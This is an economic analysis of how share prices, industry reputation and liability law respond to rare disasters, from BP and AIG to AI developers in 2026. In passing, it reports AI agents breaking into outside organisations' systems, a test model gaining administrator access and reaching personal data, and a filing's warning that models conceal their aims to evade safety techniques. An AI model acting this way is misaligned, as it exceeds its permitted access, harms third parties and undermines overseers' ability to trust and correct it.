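BP's shares reacted slowly to the oil spill. In the first ten days the company lost about $25 billion, or 12% of its value, and perhaps half of that loss was abnormal. Laguna and Capelle-Blancard (2010), in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?*, point out that the steepest fall in that period came after 28 April, when investors already knew about the oil but the government declared the spill nationally significant and President Obama said that BP would be responsible for the cost of the clean-up. BP eventually put its total bill at about $65 billion, close to the market value it had still not recovered by the end of 2010. Lost sales to drivers played a small part. Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings measured the fall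 in sales at BP's petrol stations and found that BP's earlier green advertising had softened it.

Boeing's first 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The shares fell nearly 7% that day but reached a record high the following March. Nine days later, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Most of Boeing's losses came from the grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's customers are airlines, which had bargaining power that passengers lacked. When Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in 2021 for about $2.5 billion, $1.77 billion was for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead, who also sued separately. Airlines that wanted to leave had only one real alternative, Airbus, which had already sold years of production of its competing model.

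CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, is the closest of the three to an AI developer. It sent a bad update to its customers' computers, and hospitals, banks and airlines stopped working on the same morning. The insurance analyst Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. At its lowest, CrowdStrike's market value had fallen by more than five times that amount, so for a few weeks its loss exceeded the estimated harm. Then it became clear that nearly all of its customers were staying, since switching security software across thousands of machines is expensive and CrowdStrike gave them extra products to make up for the outage. Passengers stranded by the airlines' computers had no contract with CrowdStrike and got nothing from it.

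Markets are better at punishing a disaster when the victims are customers, but only if those customers can leave and have somewhere better to go. For most people harmed by a disaster, the company's punishment depends on courts and regulators. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell trust market forces and regulation to keep widely sold products safe, but they were writing about products whose buyers bear the harm.

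### Shared reputation

A disaster may also hurt companies that were not involved. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation and killed nobody, but investors sold shares in other companies that ran reactors. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna summarize two event studies. In one, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, had an abnormal loss of about 45% over March and April. In the other, utilities that depended heavily on nuclear power lost about 7% over 30 trading days, while those with no reactors lost about 1%. Utilities whose reactors came from the same manufacturer as the damaged one did no worse than the other heavily nuclear companies, which suggests that investors had become wary of nuclear power in general.

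The punishment here was far larger than the physical harm. That gave the owners of safe plants a reason to worry about the careless ones, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. INPO sent teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. It then showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility had to face colleagues whose businesses he was endangering.

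Embarrassment did not always make a plant improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then complained to the company's board, and the utility's top executives left. Rees argues that INPO had so much influence partly because everyone knew the commission could step in.

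After Bhopal, the chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. Its Responsible Care programme asked members to follow a code of good practice, but at first it had no outside inspections and did not expel members who ignored the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

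Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. He treats this as a collective action problem, because a developer that pays for more safety also protects its rivals' reputations, so each has a reason to spend too little and hope that the others will be careful. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) solved this problem for electricity companies that served separate territories and could not take one another's customers. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and one developer's accident could increase another's sales.

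AI developers show some signs of feeling exposed to one another's failures. Anthropic searched its old test records because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack, and it found its own break-ins. But each company chooses what outside reviewers may see, and neither has to show its results to the other. No group of AI developers has yet graded its members the way INPO does.

### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer of 2026

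OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when they disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so no event study of their share prices is possible. The nearest substitutes are revenue, which shows what customers did, and the prices investors offered in the following months.

OpenAI's revenue kept growing, though reports disagree about how fast. In August, about three weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, *The Business Times* put the company's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) above $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. The Paypers (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in October OpenAI told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

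The two later figures can both be right only if they measure different things. The $50 billion is more believable, because it reportedly comes from what OpenAI told investors and fits the August figure. Axios's sources may have been describing the year-end forecast, but no one has confirmed that. Even by the lower figure, revenue rose by as much as a quarter in about two months.

It is hard to say how much of this growth reflects customers' trust. OpenAI was trying to raise money when it gave investors the number. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in September and cut the prices of its cheaper models, which it said had increased usage. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, and there is no similar company without incidents to compare it with.

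Investors were still willing to put in money. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, compared with $852 billion in March. Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than four months after disclosing its own break-ins, and raised $81.3 billion in what Reuters called the largest stock market debut on record. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, counting only shares already issued.

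In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and again after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November. The Paypers does not cite the break-ins as a reason for either cut, though Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably.

These results fit the evidence on pollution. The victims were outsiders, OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers lost nothing, and courts had not yet ordered either company to pay anything substantial. But no one has reported large losses from the incidents, so there was little harm to punish, and the results don't show that investors and customers would be equally calm about a disaster. The nuclear utilities lost far more over an accident that killed nobody. Union Carbide's shareholders lost less than a third of their money in the first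 month after a disaster that killed thousands.

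## Whether financial markets price rare losses in advance

Investors can mark down a careless company before a disaster only if they spot the rare risk behind its good record. They have long faced this problem, because some investments earn a steady profit in most years and lose nearly everything in a bad one.

Suppose a fund with $100 million charges $1.5 million a year to cover someone else's $100 million loss, which happens on average once in 50 years. Covering the loss costs $2 million a year on average, so the fund loses an average of $500,000 a year. But the chance of ten years without the loss is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and after ten such years the fund has collected $15 million and its clients have never had a bad year. A client who at first thought the fund was equally likely to carry this risk or no risk should still put the chance of the risk at 45%.

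### Funds that sell disaster insurance

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), by the MIT finance professor Andrew Lo, calculates what a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners would have earned from 1992 to 1999. The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below an agreed level, in this case about 7% below where it stood at the time of the sale, so the fund was selling insurance against a sharp fall in share prices.

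| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Return above the safe rate per unit of volatility (Sharpe ratio) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund did so well partly because share prices did not crash in those eight years. Lo also showed that a manager can copy the pay-off of a sold put by trading ordinary shares in the right amounts. A client who looked through those trades would probably not see the danger.

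In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that no pay scheme based only on a fund's returns can attract skilled managers and put off gamblers. If a skilled manager reliably earns 10% a year more than a safe investment, a manager with no skill can imitate him by taking a fair bet each year that adds 10% with a probability of 10/11 and loses the whole fund with a probability of 1/11. The imitator has a 91% chance of matching the skilled manager for one year and a 62% chance for five.

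Clients could require managers to put up their own money and lose it if the fund collapses. Suppose each manager deposits $11 million and gets a bonus if the fund does not collapse. The gambler loses his deposit one time in 11, which costs him $1 million on average, and collects the bonus the other ten times, so a bonus below $1.1 million will deter him. But the skilled manager could earn an extra 10% on his $11 million, or $1.1 million, by investing it himself, so he will not work for less than that. In general, if the deposit is E and the extra return is x, the bonus must exceed Ex to attract the skilled manager, and any bonus that large also attracts the gambler. Foster and Young concluded that postponing bonuses or taking them back after a loss would not solve the problem unless clients could also see what the manager was doing with the money.

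An AI developer that skips an expensive precaution resembles the underpriced fund. It saves money every year, and its record will probably stay clean for some time. The chatbot that caused a catastrophe once in a trillion responses had an 80% chance of avoiding one for 90 days, almost the same as the fund's chance of getting through ten years. People who see only the record cannot tell such a developer from one that has found a cheap way to be safe.

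The comparison has limits. Foster and Young's gambler knows he is taking a hidden risk, whereas a developer may believe that its model is safe. A fund's clients have a strong reason to investigate because they lose their own money if it collapses, but the victims of an AI accident may be strangers to the developer. Anyone who knows that a fund has sold put options can look up their price, but a dangerous habit in a language model has no market price. However, an inspector can look beyond a developer's accident record to how it tests and contains its models, which is the kind of evidence that Foster and Young thought clients needed.

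### What investors missed before 2008

The insurer American International Group (AIG) did something similar through a unit that sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad. By the end of 2007, the unit had covered about $527 billion of debt that looked extremely safe, including about $78 billion in pools that contained mortgages and similar loans. In August 2007, the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could not see a realistic way for AIG to lose even a dollar on the contracts.

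The contracts also obliged AIG to hand over cash as security if the debt lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Both happened, and in September 2008 AIG ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's total commitments later reached about $182 billion. AIG's shares traded at about $70 in June 2007, after it had sold most of the mortgage contracts, but closed below $4 on the day of the rescue.

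Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford offered an explanation for such low prices in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009). Banks pooled many debts and sold the pool in slices, with the safest slice losing money only after all the others had lost theirs. That slice would fail only if a great many borrowers defaulted together, which happens in a severe recession.

Credit ratings measure how likely a default is but not whether it would happen in a recession. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of becoming worthless this year. One fails at random, and the other fails only in a severe recession, when investors have lost jobs and savings and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to them. Investors should want an extra 1% a year for holding the first and 3% for holding the second, even though both would have the same rating. Coval, Jurek and Stafford used the prices of stock options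 to estimate what investors normally charge for bearing losses in a crisis. They found that the safest slices of corporate debt pools paid far less than that.

Investors may also have left the crisis out of their calculations. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled this in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In their model, banks create securities that are safe in every situation investors think about and fail in the one they ignore. Because the securities seem safe, investors buy far too many of them. When news reminds them of the situation they ignored, they all try to sell. If people neglect AI risk in the same way, a clean record will hide the danger and also lead businesses to rely on an AI model in more places, so the eventual failure will do more damage.

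Some analysts had estimated the losses from a fall in house prices before the subprime crisis. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, describes an August 2005 report in which analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers calculated that pools of risky mortgages would lose about 17% of their value if house prices fell 5% a year for three years. The analysts called this scenario a meltdown and gave it a 5% probability. Gerardi and colleagues concluded that analysts had understood how much damage falling house prices would do but had thought such a fall very unlikely.

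Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang (2012) disputed the claim that investors had underpriced the safest slices. In *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, they used a model that also accounted for how the cost of default insurance varied with the length of the contract. By that standard, prices before the crisis were reasonable. The model could explain prices during the crisis only if investors had begun to allow for a sudden catastrophe. Even on this account, then, investors began charging for a catastrophe only when one was under way.

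### Whether markets learn only from the first loss

Until October 1987, traders priced options roughly as if share prices followed a bell curve, which makes a one-day fall of 20% practically impossible. On 19 October the S&P 500 fell by 20.5%, and traders have charged much more for protection against large falls ever since. In *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices* (1996), Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein worked out the probabilities that would justify the new prices. On those probabilities, a 36% fall within a year was about ten times as likely as on the bell curve, and a 46% fall about 100 times as likely. These figures reflect both how likely traders think a crash is and how much extra they will pay to be protected from one. If an option that pays $100 in a crash costs $2, buyers may think a crash has a 2% chance, or they may think it has a 1% chance and be willing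 to pay double for protection.

Traders had priced in some risk before the 1987 crash, though. David Bates, in *The Crash of '87: Was It Expected?* (1991), found that protection against a crash was unusually expensive from October 1986 to August 1987. The price then dropped, and in the last two months before the crash it no longer reflected a strong fear of one.

The high prices of put options since 1987 are good evidence that investors can keep paying for protection through calm years. Those prices are part of the reason Capital Decimation Partners would have earned so much in the calm 1990s.

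The prices of options on individual companies can also reflect a loss that has not happened yet. *Carbon Tail Risk* (Emirhan Ilhan, Zacharias Sautner and Grigory Vilkov, 2021) found that protection against a large fall in share price cost more for companies with high carbon emissions. For those companies, it cost even more when public attention to climate change was high, and less after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Carbon emissions harm outsiders, as many AI accidents would, and investors saw the emitters as riskier because they feared that governments would one day make those companies pay. But the investors could draw on years of public debate about climate laws, and anyone can estimate a company's emissions.

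Economists have used rare disasters to explain why shares pay so much more than safe debt. From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while safe short-term debt returned less than 1%. Ordinary recessions are too mild to justify that gap. Thomas Rietz, in *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution* (1988), suggested that investors demanded the extra return because of a small chance of economic collapse. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), Robert Barro counted 60 cases in 35 countries in which output per person fell by 15% or more, a chance of about 1.7% per country per year. The average fall was 29%, and the worst was 64%.

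A simplified version of the theory gives the extra return that investors should want for bearing this risk:

extra return ≈ p × b × [(1 − b)^(−θ) − 1]

Here p is the yearly probability of a disaster, b is the fraction by which it reduces both people's spending and the value of shares, and θ measures how much people dislike risk. The term (1 − b)^(−θ) is the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to its value before. With p at 1.7% and θ at 4, a disaster of average size, 29%, justifies an extra return of only about 1.5 points a year, while a 40% disaster justifies about 4.6 points. The worst disasters therefore explain most of the extra return, just as they accounted for most of the expected loss in the earlier example of a system with cheap and expensive failures.

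In *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011), David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin found that option prices implied smaller probabilities of extreme losses than the historical record of economic collapses did. Some of the extra return on shares over safe bonds may therefore have nothing to do with fear of disasters.

Even if Barro is right, investors had many wars and depressions to learn from, and the option traders of 1986 knew about the crash of 1929. No AI disaster has happened on that scale, so investors would have to price one without a precedent.

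### Anthropic's share sale

Financial markets got a chance to price rare losses in advance when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. An American company files this document before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, SpaceX used only 38 pages for risks when it sold shares earlier in the year.

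Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well they were aligned. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. In one, a model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and reached someone's personal information (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic also expected an accident at any leading developer to damage the whole industry's reputation, as Trout predicted.

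These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Shareholders can sue a company that hides an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to mention every risk, and American rules don't require the company to estimate probabilities. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but that is his personal estimate.

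Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had been frank. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complained that Anthropic had mentioned human extinction only briefly and had played down the danger to look like a normal company. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* took the more cynical view that such a warning does a company no harm when it is selling shares and helps to create a buzz. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic had counted these harms only as possible costs to its shareholders. He wants it to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else.

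Demand was strong despite the warnings, so Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each instead of the planned 825 million at $70 to $78.

| Date (2026) | Share price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the opening, $97.17 at the close | First day of trading |
| 24 November | Below $76 | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
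| 27 November | $91.88 | AI shares were recovering |
| Early December | About $125 | Nasdaq announces that Anthropic will join its index of 100 large companies |

The December price comes from *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, so it may not be exact. If it is roughly right, the shares rose by about two-thirds in two or three weeks.

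The explanations analysts gave for these swings had nothing to do with catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* listed high valuations, the cost of data centres, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models. On the day of the steepest fall, Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was unclear. In September, before the sale, Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) found that talk of an apocalypse did not trouble investors.

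At the end of November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) mentions this in an automated report on a day when the shares opened 5% higher. The delay did not obviously hurt the share price, but we can't tell whether investors welcomed it or merely put up with it, because AI shares in general were rising and investors expected index funds to start buying Anthropic.

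OpenAI may have fared worse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its share sale after the Hugging Face attack, probably until 2027, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). He may have had reasons other than the attack. Until OpenAI is listed, investors cannot show what they think of its safety by selling its shares and buying Anthropic's.

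### What a share price can reveal

Suppose a company pays its shareholders D a year, growing at a rate g, and they want a return of r. If there is also a constant yearly chance h that an accident will make the shares worthless, the shares are worth approximately:

V = D / (r − g + h)

If r − g is 3%, a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of ruin lowers a company's value by about 3%, and a one-in-100 chance lowers it by 25%. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, counting only shares already issued. A 3% fall in that value would be about $33 billion, enough to fund many precautions.

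Nobody knows what the shares would be worth without the risk. Around the time of the sale, Morningstar valued a share at $92, and Arete Research set a target of $300. Investors who see a one-in-100 yearly chance of ruin and investors who see none could both arrive at a price in that range.

Options might be more informative, because the price of a put that pays out only after a very large fall depends mostly on the chance of such a fall. Options on Anthropic were trading within a week of the listing, with almost 500,000 contracts changing hands by noon on 24 November. But such a put would pay out whether the shares collapsed because of an AI accident or because investors decided they had overpaid for AI.

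Even a perfectly accurate price would leave out much of the harm from a very large accident because, as in Ball's cyberattack example, the owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

Some shareholders would bear part of the damage that an AI-caused shutdown did to other companies. Funds that copy the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion of assets, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). From 21 December they will own Anthropic alongside many companies that such a shutdown would hurt. But an index fund buys whatever is in the index and does not value a reckless company's shares any lower. It also cannot easily outvote the management, because Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

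Investors therefore influence Anthropic mainly through the price at which it can sell more shares. That price could matter a good deal, because at the end of September the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

A high share price might not mean that investors feel safe. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Channel 4 News in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that people were buying Anthropic as a last chance to make money before something worse happened, perhaps to their own jobs. Someone who expects AI to take her job might sensibly buy shares in the company that will profit from it, and might pay more for them the more she fears AI.

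If AI killed everyone, no investment would pay anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* adds that Anthropic's shares might be equally worthless if AI went so well that money stopped mattering. Bondholders normally do better than shareholders when a company fails, so comparing the prices of its stock and bonds gives a clue to the risk of failure. But Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's bonds offer a fair return at about 8.5%, points out that the stock and the bonds would perform identically after human extinction. The same is true of put options, catastrophe bonds and every other company's shares, so comparing the prices of different investments cannot reveal what chance investors give to extinction.

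### Interest rates and extinction

Investors who expected extinction would still have a choice between spending their money now and saving it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this to look for signs of AI risk in interest rates. Their essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023) takes its title from artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all available information. They started from a standard equation for the interest rate after inflation:

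r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their spending, θ is again their dislike of risk (which in this model also measures how much they want to spread spending evenly over time), and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. People see less need to save if they expect to be much richer in future or to be dead, so interest rates have to be higher to attract savings.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether markets expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction. Very fast growth would raise companies' profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could move either way. In international data, they found higher long-term rates where forecasters expected faster growth. Because long-term rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within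 the next 30 years.

Interest rates are better evidence against near-certainty among investors than against moderate expectations of risk. If investors were sure that the economy would soon grow by 30% a year, interest rates would be very high. A moderate chance of extinction would be much harder to detect. A 20% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.74% a year, so it would add about 0.74 points to a 30-year interest rate. The rate on 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds rose by about three points between the end of 2021 and October 2023, mostly while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. An extra 0.74 points could easily have gone unnoticed in that rise.

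The prospect of a smaller disaster moves interest rates in the opposite direction from the prospect of extinction. People who fear losing their jobs or living through a depression save more, which lowers rates. If investors worried about both extinction and a severe AI accident that most people would survive, the two effects could partly cancel, making the risk harder to infer from interest rates.

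It is also unclear who would correct the market if it was wrong. A trader who expected extinction could bet against long-term bonds. If the 30-year rate rose by two points, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 45% of its value, and she would make a large profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think such profits give traders a good reason to act. But she would benefit only if other investors came to share her fears while there was still time to spend the money.

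In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured American bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would be expected to rise if each release had made investors more afraid of extinction or more confident of explosive growth. Investors may instead have lowered their estimates of future growth, or decided that extreme outcomes in both directions were less likely. Yields move for many reasons, so the average of a small number of releases is not strong evidence on its own.

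Even if interest rates reflected the danger accurately, they would give developers little reason to be careful. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to the borrowing costs of reckless AI companies, careful ones and companies outside the industry. If a reckless company made itself safer, rates would fall for all of them, and it would get only a tiny share of the benefit.

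## Whether liability reaches losses larger than the firm

A court can make a particular company pay for the harm it caused, but it cannot take more than the company has.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out what follows from this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident would do harm worth L, the best level of spending for society is the one that minimises

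x + p(x) × L

A firm that has assets A, and must pay for whatever harm it causes, cannot lose more than A. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

If a liable firm's assets cover the loss from an accident, it pays the full loss and so chooses the right amount of care. If the loss is larger than its assets, the firm behaves as though the accident would cost only what those assets are worth.

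Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss, and a precaution costing $20 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The Tech Portal gives $1.5 trillion as Anthropic's approximate value at its offer price, counting shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued.

| | Society | The company's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
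| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the precaution | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Saving | $40 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The precaution is worth twice as much to society as it costs, but the owners would lose $8 billion a year by paying for it. So they turn it down, even though they know the odds exactly and would lose everything in the accident. The company would have to be worth $2.5 trillion for the owners to break even on the precaution.

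This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, a company that had taken the precaution would owe nothing, so the precaution would save the owners the full $15 billion. That is still too little to justify the precaution, but a company worth $2 trillion would now take it. Shavell found that negligence can give a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive than strict liability does, as long as courts know which precautions to expect.

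T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets can also push firms towards more care. If an accident bankrupts a firm, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions are in effect slightly cheaper for it. In the example, this effect is worth $20 billion times the remaining 0.2% chance of an accident, or $40 million a year. Trout notes that the effect matters less when accidents are rarer.

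### What owners lose and what victims collect

The owners' $1.5 trillion is mostly the value of expected future profits, and victims can't collect profits that the company will never make. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which would pay less than three cents for each dollar of a $5 trillion loss, even if the company owed nothing to anyone else. But it had promised to spend $69.8 billion over the following 12 months. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for the contracts it cannot cancel whether or not it uses the computing power, so suppliers would compete with victims for the money.

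Insurance would add little. OpenAI had only about $300 million of coverage for new AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Victims can sometimes become part owners of the company that harmed them. PG&E, a California electricity company, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after its equipment had started deadly wildfires, and it agreed to pay the victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. The shares had value because people still needed electricity. An AI developer might have less to hand over, because much of its value lies in its software, its reputation and its staff. Trout notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, within days more than 700 employees threatened to leave.

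Firms are much more likely to be able to pay for smaller disasters. In 2025 Trout asked whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers could cover. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. He thought startups, including Anthropic, probably could not, though Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money. Anthropic now holds more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments. BP's bill of about $65 billion for Deepwater Horizon shows that courts and governments can collect very large sums from a company that has them.

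### Evidence from smaller companies

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for the effect of limited assets in industries that exposed workers to carcinogens, where a company might face lawsuits decades later. A large company could protect itself by leaving the dangerous work to small ones with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. Small companies may also have multiplied in dangerous industries for other reasons, which are hard to rule out by comparing industries.

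Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) offers a cleaner test. Oil and gas companies in Texas are supposed to plug their wells and clean up the sites, but a small company could go bankrupt and leave the state to do it. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring companies to post a bond or an equivalent to cover these costs. The rule took effect at different times for different companies, so Boomhower could compare companies already subject to it with those that were not yet.

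When oil producers had to put up money in advance, about 6% left the business straight away, mostly small companies that tended to have worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest carried on as before, and pollution fell. This is what Shavell's model predicts, because companies that had never expected to pay for the damage had been drilling too much and too carelessly.

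However, the Texas bonds were at most $250,000, and nobody could post a bond for $5 trillion. The finding about small companies may apply more directly to AI. Trajectory Labs, the research company whose agents probed Epoch AI's website, was reportedly using Google's model. If such a company caused a disaster, it would probably have little money to pay its victims, who would then have to prove that the model's maker shared the blame.

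### Why a developer that can pay may not have to

In the example above, the company always pays in full and immediately. If victims could prove their case only half the time, and the company survived unharmed the rest of the time, the precaution would save the owners $6 billion a year instead of $12 billion. If the company also paid ten years late, without interest, and its owners discounted future costs at 10% a year, the saving would fall to $2.3 billion a year.

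Victims first have to discover that someone harmed them, and who it was, which Australia might never have done in the Medicare case.

In a negligence case, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil emphasises that not building or releasing the system does not normally count as one. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, it could cause a disaster without anyone having been negligent.

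A developer cannot excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat owner for not having a working radio, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same test, a company that refused to spend $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $40 billion would be negligent. But the judge in the tugboat case knew that storms were common, whereas the victims of an AI disaster would have to show that the yearly chance of such a disaster had been near 1%, which may be impossible.

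American courts also generally refuse compensation to strangers who have lost only money. If an AI agent brought down a payment system, a shop that lost a week's sales would probably get nothing from the developer, unless it had a contract or the failure had damaged its property. Most of the harm from such an accident could be of this kind, so a developer that was clearly at fault and had plenty of money could still pay for only a small part of the loss.

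If a criminal uses a model to cause damage, the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible. Kierans and colleagues want courts to treat AI companies like nuclear plant operators, who are liable for what intruders do if the plant's security was inadequate.

Large cases are slow. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for the victims. In 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

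Companies may also expect a government rescue, which economists call charity hazard. If the owners of the $1.5 trillion company expected a rescue to preserve half its value, the precaution would be worth only $6 billion a year to them. But a rescue doesn't have to protect the owners. When the United States rescued AIG, it took almost 80% of the company.

### The law at the end of 2026

No US federal statute sets out what an AI developer owes after a mass accident. Victims would sue under state law, mainly for negligence. They could also claim that the model was a defective product, if the court accepted that software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a teenage user.

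California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. California's law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives accident victims no new right to compensation.

Illinois legislators also considered a bill, SB 3444, to protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports on its website and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. According to a WIRED article reproduced on SoylentNews, OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on reducing the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said the bill had little chance of passing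 and that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed such an exemption.

Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer would pay for an accident that did $900 million of property damage but not for one that did $1.1 billion. In Shavell's model, a firm that causes a loss larger than its assets still pays everything it has. Under the bill, the damages would drop to zero, and the developer's only remaining reasons to take care would be its wish to survive and its fear that a court would find it reckless.

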